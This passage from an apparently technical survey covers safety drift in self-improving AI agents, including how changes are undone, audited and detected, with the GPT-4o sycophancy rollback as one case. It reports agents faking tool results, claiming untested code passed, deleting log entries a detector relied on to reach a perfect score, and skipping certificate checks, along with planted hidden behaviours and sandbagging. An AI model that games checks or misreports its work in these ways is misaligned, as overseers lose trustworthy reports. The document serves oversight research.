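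Harmful instructions in a scaffold can also last. Pu and colleagues report a case in which such instructions passed to successor agents and continued to affect their work even after further evolution on clean tasks. A search is unlikely to remove such instructions unless a test penalises their effects.

### From the prompt into the weights

Subliminal learning is an accidental version of something that developers can do on purpose, which is to train a prompt's effect into the weights. They run the model with the prompt, collect its answers, delete the prompt from the records and train the model on what remains. If s is the prompt, x a request and y an answer, the aim is

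p_new(y | x) ≈ p_old(y | s, x)

The new model then behaves without the prompt roughly as the old one did with it. Suppose a scaffold search adds "Don't stop to ask permission" to the bug-repair agent's prompt, and the company later trains the model on the agent's successful rollouts. Deleting the sentence from the prompt may no longer make the agent start asking again. The model could also stop asking permission in the email program, which never used the prompt.

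This works best when a prompt changes what the model tends to do, and less well when the scaffold supplies facts about the situation. In Tian and colleagues' web-navigation experiment, for example, training couldn't make up for a page the model was no longer shown.

The prompt doesn't have to shape the answers themselves. It can enter the weights through the choice of training data. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing collection of requests, each with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. It gives each pair the score

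w = [log p(r⁺ | s, x) − log p(r⁻ | s, x)] − [log p(r⁺ | x) − log p(r⁻ | x)]

The first bracket is how much the model favours r⁺ with the prompt, and the second is how much it favours r⁺ without it. If the two answers are equally probable without the prompt, and r⁺ is twice as probable as the other with it, then w = log 2, or about 0.69. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give a model the prompt's bias, even though none of the answers were generated with that prompt. A loop that uses a prompted model to choose which rollouts to train on might have a similar unintended effect.

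Keeping the prompt in the training examples has a different result, because the model may tie the new behaviour to it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt in every example that asked for false answers. With that prompt in place, 11.6% of the model's answers to the standard questions about other subjects were misaligned. The researchers saw no misalignment when the prompt asked for correct answers instead. A developer who removed the original prompt would see a well-behaved model, but the behaviour would still be in the weights, and a prompt close enough to the old one could bring it out. When another model had written the false training answers, the rate under the original prompt was 21.6%.

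Changes to the weights can also affect the scaffold. In the *VERSE* experiments, the search added fixes for the small model's quirks to the scaffold, and they stayed there after the model was removed. A model that has picked up a bad habit in training could likewise write it into the agent's memory as advice, which a replacement model would read when it starts work.

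## What it takes to undo a change

Undoing a change can mean restoring an earlier version of the agent, removing one change while keeping later ones, or repairing what the agent has already done outside its own system. Suppose the bug-repair agent starts skipping failing tests after Monday's update and gets much better at reading error logs after Wednesday's. If a developer notices the skipped tests on Friday, going back to Sunday's version is easy but loses Wednesday's improvement. Removing only the test-skipping is harder, and neither fixes the faulty patches users accepted during the week.

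### Restoring an earlier version

If the developer kept a copy of an earlier version, they can restore it exactly, whether it consists of weights or a scaffold, without understanding what went wrong. Copies of weights take up more space. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 gigabytes, while an agent's prompts and code may fit in less than a megabyte.

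The copy has to include everything the loop can change. If the developer restores the old checkpoint but leaves the memory alone, the agent will still read any bad advice that the faulty version saved there. Restoring only the weights or only the scaffold can also create a mismatched pair, and mismatched pairs did substantially worse than matched ones in the *HarnessForge* experiments.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint discards every improvement made since it was saved, so more is lost the longer a fault goes unnoticed. If Cursor ran Composer's five-hour training cycle continuously and found a fault after a week, going back to the last good checkpoint would discard more than 30 later updates.

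### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT because an update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't based on an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

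OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Its standard test scores generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block future releases.

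The release and its reversal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to release the update, and finished on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring usage and user feedback, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

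OpenAI quickly fixed part of the problem with a new prompt and fixed it completely by restoring the old weights. The switch took a day, even though an earlier version was available, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Restoring the old weights meant OpenAI didn't have to work out which change was at fault, but it also lost whatever the update had improved.

### Removing one change and keeping the rest

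Take a model with only two weights, a and b, whose output is a × b. One update raises a from 1 to 2. A later update adjusts b so that the output reaches a target of 3. The developer then decides that the update to a was a mistake and reverses it:

| Version | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the update to a | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| After the update to b | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| With the update to a removed | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

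Nobody trained or tested the version in the last row. The update to a originally raised the output by 1, but removing it lowers the output by 1.5, because the update to b relied on it. Writing Δ for the size of each update shows where the extra 0.5 comes from:

(a + Δa)(b + Δb) = ab + bΔa + aΔb + ΔaΔb

3 = 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5

The final term exists only while both updates are in place, so removing either update also removes that term. If the output were a + b, with no such term, the developer could subtract either update without affecting what the other contributes.

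"Keeping the later update" is also ambiguous. The developer could keep its value, b = 1.5, or its purpose, which was to reach 3. With a back at 1, reaching 3 requires b = 3, which the developer would have to find by training again. The equivalent for a real model is to return to the checkpoint before the bad update and rerun all the later ones. This takes a lot of compute and requires logs that allow a replay. If the later updates trained on the agent's own rollouts, those rollouts may also contain the bad habit.

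**Machine unlearning** tries to remove the influence of particular training data without this retraining. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen the data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) studies methods that use only the data to be forgotten, such as gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training update to make the unwanted answers less likely.

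Unlearning by gradient ascent has a basic limit, proved for simple linear models that trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. The two orders produce slightly different weights, and each step of gradient ascent magnifies part of that difference. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the models' predictions is at least C(1 + ρ)²ᵗ, where t is the number of steps and C and ρ are positive. The same procedure therefore can't make both models match one that never saw the data to be removed.

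Yu and colleagues found a similar dependence on order in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same four datasets, changing only when it learned to refuse unsafe requests, and then tried to make it unlearn the refusals. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of refusing by 14.9 when refusal training came first, but by only 2.9 when it came last. For some models, the effect on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. These results don't cover methods that also use the data the model should retain, or that prepare for removal during the original training.

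Edits to single facts should be easier to separate, because they change only one or a few layers of the model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, changed 100 facts in Llama 3 8B and tried to reverse 50 of them without a copy of the original model. They compared three methods:

- Removing the strongest components of the edited weight matrix, an approach from *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), made the model's prediction match the original for 79% of the 50 facts. It preserved only 31% of the other edits.
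- Their own method, which shrinks selected entries within those components, restored 76% and preserved 84%.
- Using an existing editing method to change the 50 facts back also restored 76%, and preserved 91%.

When the original edits were spread over several layers, the last two methods each restored 59%, and they preserved 55% and 77% of the other edits, respectively. Habits learned through reinforcement learning are probably harder to separate, since that training can change weights throughout the model.

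### Reverting code and prompts

Reverting one change to a program can leave the same kind of untested combination. Suppose an early change adds the function that runs the tests, and a later one uses the test results to attempt a second patch. Removing the early change makes Python stop with an error when the agent calls the missing function. If both changes edited the same lines, version-control software will usually report a conflict before anyone runs the program.

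Other reverts fail silently. For example, an early change might make the agent's command tool measure time limits in seconds instead of milliseconds, and a later change might use the tool to list the project's files with a limit of 15. Reverting the early change would then make the tool stop after 15 milliseconds and return an empty list, and the agent would keep running without the file names it used to get.

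Undoing a prompt edit rarely causes an error. If one edit adds a rule about tests and another says "Apply the rule above to documentation too", deleting the rule leaves a sentence that refers to nothing, but the model will still respond to it somehow. Changing weights is similar, since a weight of 1.5 is as valid as a weight of 3, and a language model with badly chosen weights may still write fluently. In both cases, only testing the agent's behaviour can reveal the problem.

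A single bad line can be hard to remove once other versions have inherited it. The harmful instructions that Pu and colleagues describe came from a poisoned benchmark. Some of its tasks used websites whose identity certificates the agent couldn't verify, and a hyperagent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the check. Switching to clean tasks didn't remove the harmful instructions, which persisted through further evolution. In a search with an archive, a developer would have to delete them from every affected version, because any of those versions could be the next parent.

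### When an adapter comes off cleanly

An adapter is the easiest weight change to remove, because switching it off restores the original computation. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses this property for unlearning. Its method inserts small matrices that at first have no effect on the model, then trains only those, so a developer can later remove the whole edit.

A developer who has merged the adapter into the original weights can reverse the merge, apart from small rounding errors, by subtracting the same product BA. This requires a copy of B and A, and the merged weights must not have changed since, because later training will have adjusted them with the adapter in place.

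When several adapters are in use at once, subtracting one leaves exactly the weights that the others produce without it, but the model may behave unexpectedly. If one adapter was trained on top of another, removing the earlier one gives the same result as in the two-weight example.

Adapters trained separately can also interfere with each other. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) combined four adapters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which lowered its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 70.7% to 60.3%. A different merging method, which scaled down the adapters' contributions, brought accuracy back to 70.5%. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) links such interference to conflicts in the model's final layers and questions the assumption that adapters' effects add up. These experiments combined adapters rather than removing them, but if the effects don't add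 up, a developer can't predict what removing one adapter will do from how each behaves alone.

### Removed or only suppressed

A developer without a clean copy can try to train the bad behaviour away, but it is hard to know whether it has gone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes true forgetting from suppression, in which the model stops producing something under ordinary prompts but could still produce it under others. The survey classes most gradient-based unlearning methods as suppression and calls true forgetting an open problem.

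One way to study this is to correct a model and then train it further. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with two faulty versions of gpt-oss-20b. One had been trained on insecure code and gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of general questions. The other had learned to follow false hints in multiple-choice tests, and did so on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

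He and colleagues compared ordinary training on good answers with GRPO and a method of their own called PEARL. PEARL saves bad responses from the faulty model, cuts them off at random points and rewards the model for recovering from there. These are the rates of bad behaviour after each correction, and again after further training:

| Correction | Misaligned answers | After 18,000 examples of insecure code | Following false hints | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
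|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 3.8% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | under 2% | 2.0% | 4.1% |

The first two methods seem to reduce misaligned answers almost equally well until the model is trained on insecure code again, so a low rate just after correction is a poor guide to how long the correction will last. PEARL lasted best in this test. On a smaller model that followed false hints, however, training on good answers was more durable when He and colleagues retrained the model on 2,000 bad examples.

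These figures don't prove that the old habits were still there, because training on insecure code could teach misalignment afresh, even to a model that had lost it completely. The original gpt-oss-20b followed the false hints 26.1% of the time before anyone taught it to, so the later increase may have been a partial return to that tendency. Further training on unrelated reasoning problems barely changed the misaligned model, which is some evidence that a correction can last.

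Corrections can also do damage. On the smaller model, gradient ascent cut the rate of following false hints to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. With GRPO, the same model kept following the hints unless it first had a short round of training on good answers, because otherwise it made so few good attempts that GRPO had little to reinforce.

Experiments on forgotten knowledge give stronger evidence of suppression. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few examples related to the forgotten material restored all of it, while unrelated examples didn't. Training on biology could restore forgotten knowledge about cyberattacks. Full recovery from so few examples is hard to explain if the model had to relearn everything. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless data can also revive forgotten content. It attributes this to similar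 syntax, so data on a harmless subject may still be risky if its sentences are structured like the forgotten ones.

A behaviour can also return without the weights going back to what they were. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) changed a model's behaviour by editing its weights along one direction, then trained the model further. In some runs, much of the old behaviour came back. The further training had reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%, so comparing the weights before and after it would have suggested that the edit was still working.

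This matters more for a weight loop than for a model that developers train only once, because each cycle is further training and may revive something that an earlier correction had suppressed. Developers who have a clean checkpoint can restore it to avoid this uncertainty.

### Undo procedures for scaffolds

An agent that changes its scaffold while running can leave behind not only edited text but also a newly registered tool, an open network connection or an extra step in the chain of programs that handles every request. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can write a reliable undo procedure for each change.

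Suppose a change raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The new scaffold contains only the 60, so the undo procedure has to record the 30 before the change. If there was no limit before, it has to delete the setting instead. EvoUndo therefore applies and undoes the change from many starting points. It accepts the procedure only if the scaffold returns to its earlier state almost every time, which in the main experiment meant at least 19 times out of 20 on each of two hidden sets.

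The model gpt-oss-120b made one attempt at each of 600 tasks. In 281 cases, it produced a useful change with a working undo procedure. In another 197, the change was useful but the undo procedure failed, and in the remaining 122 the change itself didn't work. The undo procedure therefore failed for 41% of the useful changes. None of these failures came from the tasks about simple settings. The worst group, with 75 failures in 100 tasks, involved the chain of programs that handles requests, where the procedure has to restore the order of the programs as well as their contents.

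Sah and colleagues then gave the model up to four attempts to repair each failed procedure, without altering the change itself. They tried two remedies. More precise feedback told the model exactly which parts of the scaffold were still wrong. A larger set of undo operations let it restore files, network connections and ordered lists. These are the numbers of procedures repaired, out of 197:

| Feedback | Original operations | Larger set |
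|---|---|---|
| General | 0 | 180 |
| Precise | 38 | 167 |

A separate program that could see the correct earlier states reversed only 48 of the changes with the original operations, and 191 with the larger set. Most failures therefore came from missing operations, which feedback could not supply. Among the 48 changes that the original operations could reverse, precise feedback raised the number of repairs from 0 to 38. Combining precise feedback with the larger set worked slightly less well than the larger set alone, but this didn't happen with a second model, so it is too early to conclude that precise feedback hinders repair.

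Stricter testing can also lower the success rate. On 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues increased the number of starting points used during repair from 2 to 20. The rate of wrongly accepted procedures fell from 16.8% to zero, but the success rate fell from 49.7% to 35.0%.

The same 300 tasks were used to test whether a developer could undo one change while keeping a later one. Restoring a full copy of the scaffold always failed because it erased the later change. Saving and restoring only the parts touched by the unwanted change worked in all 300 cases when the later change was in a different part of the scaffold, and in 159 when it was in the same part. Procedures written by the model worked in 243 and 131 cases respectively, and never where restoring the affected parts had failed. Copying those parts directly is therefore the better choice when it is possible.

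This test checks only whether the scaffold's contents are right, not whether the agent still works well. The later changes were also independent of the ones being undone. In the two-weight example, a = 1 and b = 1.5 would pass, because a has its old value and b still has its new one.

### Effects outside the agent

EvoUndo doesn't cover outside services, and Sah and colleagues note that irreversible effects need compensation instead. If the bug-repair agent has emailed a customer to say that a bug is fixed, no program can unsend the message, but someone can send a correction. If the agent skipped tests for a week, its patches remain in users' projects after the developer restores the agent's old version. Someone has to find the patches from that week, run the missing tests and repair the code, whether the habit came from the weights or from a line in the prompt.

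The number of people affected can make this kind of repair impractical. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the rollback, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Not all of them would have used the faulty model, but it was fully released for about three days before the rollback began. Restoring the old weights changed later answers, but it couldn't withdraw the advice people had already received or reverse anything they had done because of it.

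## What a reviewer can learn from a change

Someone has to notice that a change did harm before anyone can undo it. **Auditability** is how well a reviewer can work out, from the available evidence, what changed, what the change will do, and why the loop accepted it.

Suppose a scaffold search adds 40 lines to the bug-repair agent. Of these, 36 are Python code that runs the project's tests with a time limit and passes the results to the model. The other four are instructions, including "Skip tests that have nothing to do with the bug report." In a second change, a weight loop trains an adapter of width 32 (its rank) on one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. The adapter's two factors hold 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers.

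| Question | 40 lines of scaffold | Rank-32 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Every added or removed line, in readable form | Every number, but none has a meaning of its own |
| What will it do? | Reading and testing settle the ordinary code; the instructions need trials with the model | Trials with the model, plus clues from its internal activity |
| Why did the loop accept it? | Scores, selection rule, parent version and the proposer's stated reason | Scores, selection rule, parent checkpoint, training data and reward |

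The adapter file is as complete a record of what changed as the code is. A reviewer just can't read it. The individual numbers aren't even fixed by what the adapter does. If R is any invertible matrix with 32 rows and columns, then

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

so two files can differ in all 262,144 numbers and still change the model in exactly the same way. The product BA doesn't have this ambiguity, but it usually alters all 16.8 million numbers in the original matrix. A reviewer can measure how large the alteration is without learning what behaviour it produces.

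It is about equally easy to record why the loop accepted a weight change or a scaffold change, since in both cases the candidate's score satisfied a rule. Pu and colleagues recommend linking the candidate, the test inputs and outputs, the evaluator and the decision. It also helps to record how many candidates failed, because the best of 50 noisy scores is probably a lucky one. A proposer's written reason for a change is useful too, but it may not be why the score rose.

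Developers also need to know which version is running. For an adapter, Pu and colleagues suggest recording the base model, the source of the training and which adapters are active. A checkpoint with several adapters merged into it contains no list of them, so the developer has to keep one separately.

### Reviewing ordinary code

A reviewer can check the 36 lines of Python like any other program. Reading them shows the order of the steps and what happens when the tests time out. Running them on chosen inputs shows whether they work as intended. **Static analysis**, in which software examines code without running it, can find a call to a missing function or new network access.

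An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine added a tool for replacing single passages, and many later agents built on that change. The change included a 65-line file containing five tests. One checks that the tool refuses to act, and leaves the file being edited unchanged, if the passage appears more than once. Anyone can run that test, and the result doesn't depend on a language model. But the agent that made the change also wrote the tests, so a reviewer has to check them too.

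Static analysis can also look for ways to exploit an evaluator. Pu and colleagues describe BenchShield, which analyses the parts of a program that can affect the reward and then uses records from the run to check whether the agent used them. It can miss a route that its designers didn't include. Scanning components one at a time can also miss an attack, because an attacker can split a harmful objective among several skills installed together.

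The amount of code also affects how much a reviewer can learn. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic increasingly complex and hard to interpret. A reviewer who can follow one 40-line change may not be able to follow the combined effect of 80 such changes.

### A perfect score after two changes

Lineage records are useful when a score looks too good. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to address a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote a fake tool call and result instead of using the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, though it had not run any of them.

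The search scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three programming tasks. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding imaginary tool use, and more than 1 only if it also used real tools throughout. Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 with genuine improvements, such as removing invented tool results from the model's output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it had removed the log entries that the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and the model could still invent tool results.

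The archive stores each agent's parent and the exact code that changed, so Zhang and colleagues could identify the change that defeated the detector and publish its code. If a model had learned through training to avoid the detector, they would have had only a suspicious checkpoint and its scores.

The problem wasn't obvious even though the code was readable. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", which sounds like tidying up. To see why the change mattered, a reviewer would have to know how the detector worked. Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the agent from knowing that too. They hid the checking code from it during self-modification, because agents exploited the score more often when they could see that code.

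This is one case the researchers found, so we can't use it to estimate how many exploits a lineage record would reveal. Pu and colleagues cite audits of research agents in which some exploits passed both a review of the full rollouts and a rerun on unseen tasks. They recommend checking an agent's claims against evidence that the agent didn't produce.

### Replaying an agent's history

An ordinary log may leave out the event that a reviewer needs. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) proposes ActiveGraph, a design in which the log is the main record and software works out the agent's current state from it. The log records tool calls, model responses and changes to the agent's rules as events. Software can add events but not edit old ones, and each event can point to the one that triggered it.

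Suppose the bug-repair agent changes its own instructions at step 150 of a 200-step job. A reviewer could then investigate the change in this way:

1. Replay the job up to step 149. The software takes the model's responses from the log, so it doesn't need to call the model again.
2. Create a branch at that point, leave out the new instructions and let the agent continue.
3. Compare the two runs. The software lists the items and links that differ between them.

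A stricter form of replay reruns the agent's code and stops at the first event that doesn't match the log. This can expose code that depends on something the log doesn't control, such as the current time.

Nakajima demonstrates the design on investment research into three companies. The run produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a reader can trace each claim in the final memos back to the call that produced it. The demonstration used prepared model responses. It shows that the record-keeping works, but does not show that it helps reviewers find more faults.

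Nakajima, who developed the tool, proposes using it for self-improving agents but leaves building and testing such an agent to future work. In step 2, the model writes new responses after the branch, and these can vary even when the prompt is the same. A reviewer can't separate the effect of the new instructions from chance with one pair of runs, and would need to repeat the branch many times.

Developers could keep the same kind of log for a weight loop by recording each checkpoint change as an event. The log would show when the agent's behaviour began to differ, but the reviewer would still have to find out what the new weights do.

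### The model's response is not in the code

A line in the bug-repair agent's code sends the instructions, the setup information and the bug report to the model, and a reviewer can work out exactly what that text will be. The model's response isn't in the code, so nobody can tell by reading the 40-line change which tests the model will decide "have nothing to do with the bug report".

The effect of a code change depends on how the model responds to it, which a reviewer can't see in the code. This is why the same evolved code could help one model much more than another in the Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer experiment. The model's response can affect safety as well as performance, since a workflow that looks harmless may still make an agent behave worse.

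To judge the four lines of instructions, a reviewer therefore has to run both versions on the same tasks and compare the results, just as a reviewer of weights does. The readable text still helps because it suggests which tasks to try, the obvious choice here being bug reports where the important test is in an unexpected part of the project. A reviewer of an adapter has no such hint and has to test more widely.

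### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the old bug-repair agent deletes a file without asking in 1% of its jobs, and a reviewer wants to know if an update has raised the rate to 2%. A standard approximation for the number of prompts to give each version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the old rate and q the new one. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Then

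n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

A very rare behaviour needs a different calculation, because the reviewer first has to see it. If it occurs once in 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one case in n prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That chance is about 21% with 2,300 prompts and reaches 95% at about 30,000.

Other requirements can push the numbers up:

| Aim | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
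| Detect a rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 per version |
| Do the same for each of 20 behaviours, with a 5% overall risk of any false alarm | 4,400 per version |
| Detect a rise from 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 per version |
| See a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, with 95% probability | 30,000 |

The third row is a particular problem for a loop. Ten updates that each add a tenth of a percentage point would take the rate from 1% to 2%. A reviewer who uses 2,300 prompts to compare each version with the one before it will probably miss every step. But comparing the tenth version with the original would give an 80% chance of detecting the total rise, so it makes sense to keep an old version as a fixed reference.

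The choice of prompts can matter more than the number. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, one GPT-4o model misbehaved mainly when the system prompt asked for a Python string. A reviewer who happened to use that format would need 12 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned answer, while a reviewer who used the standard questions would need about 750 or more. Adding prompts will not reveal a behaviour that appears only in situations the tests leave out.

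Counting bad answers also discards information about how bad they are. Pu and colleagues mention statistical tests for behavioural shift, which check for changes in the scores of a model's outputs. A graded score can show that answers are getting slightly worse before any of them crosses a threshold, but only for the quality it measures. If a developer repeats an ordinary test after every update, false alarms accumulate, so the test must account for the repetition.

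### Comparing internal activity

Researchers can also look inside the two versions of a model. **Model diffing** is the study of differences between a model before and after training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried a simple form of it on 33 models, each of which had some narrow extra training. Some had learned false facts about subjects such as baking, and others had learned to give risky financial advice. One had acquired a love of cats by subliminal learning. The method has four steps:

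1. Give both versions the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated text.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the old model's internal activity from the new model's at each of the first five tokens, and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Find the words that these average differences correspond to.
4. Add a stronger dose of the difference to the new model's activity while it answers ordinary requests.

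With the extra dose, the cat-loving model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by offering a cat-themed coffee. Minder and colleagues gave such results to an agent running GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the training. The agent couldn't see the training data. Another model graded its description from 1 to 5, with 2 for roughly the right subject and higher grades for specific details:

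| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Internal differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Internal differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, without internal differences | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the model's love of cats from the internal differences alone, even though the training data contained only numbers. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that model diffing can find a trait that a reviewer of the data would miss.

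The method works much less well on broader training. When Minder and colleagues mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Ordinary training for conversation left little or no detectable trace. The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can fit them all by keeping the subject active all the time, even when it reads unrelated text.

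A weight loop like SEAL's, which trains on material about a single passage, may leave a clear trace of this kind. Composer learns from users working on many different projects, so its updates probably resemble the broader training more closely. The 91% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a reviewer would detect drift in a product.

### Training a model to describe its changes

Models tend to answer unreliably when asked how training changed them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter to improve these answers. They began with 4,760 small adapters, each of which made a model refer to a particular topic, such as American basketball, only if the prompt contained a secret code. They then trained a single reading adapter on 4,660 of them. With a topic adapter and the reading adapter both attached,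 the model learned to name its hidden topic.

On the other 100 adapters, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the reading adapter and 1.21 without it. This was about as good as asking 20 questions when the secret code was already known. The method also worked on adapters of higher rank than those used in training, so a rank of 32 isn't an obstacle in itself. When training had changed all the weights, the method did less well on the Qwen model but still worked well on Google's Gemma3-4B.

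Reading adapters never recovered a secret code in 100 attempts on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that recovering a code is harder because the model can recognise it without being able to work backwards to it. A reviewer might therefore learn that an agent has a habit of skipping tests, but not which jobs trigger it. The adapters also didn't transfer to other kinds of training. One that had learned to name hidden topics scored only 1.25 when the hidden content was a news story.

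In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and more varied examples. For their main adapter, they trained about 600 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to show known behaviours, ranging from odd habits to harmful roles. They then trained one **introspection adapter** to make all these versions describe what they had learned. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

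They tested the method on models with quite different planted behaviours, most of which came from earlier audits:

| Models | What researchers had planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models in a benchmark called AuditBench | One of 14 hidden behaviours, plus training not to admit it | An investigating agent found the behaviour in 59% of attempts |
| 9 models | A willingness to answer harmful requests written in a cipher | Correct description in 57.8% of attempts |
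| 1 model | Many behaviours that exploit a reward model, serving one hidden aim | 16 of 52 behaviours, but never the aim |
| 2 models | Deliberate underperformance on tests | A claim of underperformance in 33.0% of responses |

On AuditBench, the next-best tool reached 53%, and the best earlier method that looked inside the model reached 44%. The investigating agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. A reviewer who didn't know the answer would still have to work out which guess was correct. In the cipher test, the method allowed five guesses. It revealed that the models had stopped refusing harmful requests, but not that they did so in code.

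The model with the hidden aim admitted only 2 of its 52 behaviours without the introspection adapter and 16 with it. But a reviewer who saw those 16 odd habits might correct them one by one without discovering what they had in common.

The result for deliberate underperformance needs the most care. Ten other detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably, so any signal is useful. But the introspection adapter made the same claim in 15.8% of responses from similar models that didn't underperform on purpose. Suppose one model in ten really does so. If a reviewer takes one response from each model, the share of such claims that are true is

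0.1 × 0.330 / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 19%

Taking many responses from each model would separate the two groups better, provided that the rates hold for other models.

An introspection adapter is also less effective at revealing behaviours the model already had when the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues planted two behaviours either before or after training the adapter. The model described them in 22% and 26% of responses when they were planted after, but in only 8% and 10% when they were planted before. For a weight loop, this is a reason to train the adapter on an early, well-tested checkpoint, though it isn't clear how long the adapter would keep working as the model's weights moved further from that checkpoint.

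More and better training examples may help. *WaXup* (2026) creates extra ones by averaging the weights of existing models, although averaging can't produce a behaviour that none of those models has. It also describes LoRAcles, a method that breaks an adapter into its main components and feeds them directly into a model trained to describe them.

### Side effects that nobody planted

In all these audits, researchers chose the hidden behaviour in advance and trained a model to have it. Drift is harder to study because nobody knows in advance what changed. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) came closer to this problem by collecting 213 models that other people had trained and published, not necessarily for safety purposes.

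They gave each model, and the original it came from, 1,523 prompts in 13 categories such as violence and cyberattacks. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. For each category, they calculated

shift = average score after training − average score before

A positive shift means that training made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Introspection adapters, trained to report these shifts in words, could judge models and categories of harm not included in their training. A new design, which processes the original model's activity separately from the change that training caused, generally did better than the standard one.

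This is the most relevant evidence for drift, but the correct answers still come from a set of prompts. If training made a model more likely to delete files without asking, and no prompt tested for that, the introspection adapter would have no example to learn from. When the researchers looked at how the models reached their verdicts of safer or riskier, the verdicts seemed to depend mainly on the output of the original weights in the later layers, and less on the introspection adapter.

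Yoshida and colleagues propose self-reports as a quick first check before full testing. If the agent with the rank-32 adapter reported that it now skips more tests, the reviewer would have a lead like the one the readable instruction gives in the scaffold change. The reviewer could then write bug reports where skipping a test would matter and compare how the two versions handle them. A wrong report wastes some testing time. If the model reports no change, the reviewer still needs the wider tests, because the report may have left something out.

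## Safety drift measured in both kinds of loop

A model that refuses to write a computer virus may agree after an update meant only to make it a better programmer. To find out how common this is, Shao and colleagues tested agents before and after self-improvement through weights, memory, tools and workflow. In most of the tests, they sent the agent harmful requests and counted how often it refused or otherwise answered safely.

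The agents generally got better at their own tasks. A coding agent with a memory went from solving 46% to 60% of 50 SWE-bench problems, and a workflow search raised accuracy on short programming exercises from 81.6% to 93.3%. An evaluator that scored only those tasks would have kept both updates.

### Self-trained models

For weights, Shao and colleagues used four published models that had trained with Absolute Zero, the method in which a model invents and solves its own programming problems. They compared each with the model it started from. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on three collections of harmful requests, and the percentage of refusals on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malware:

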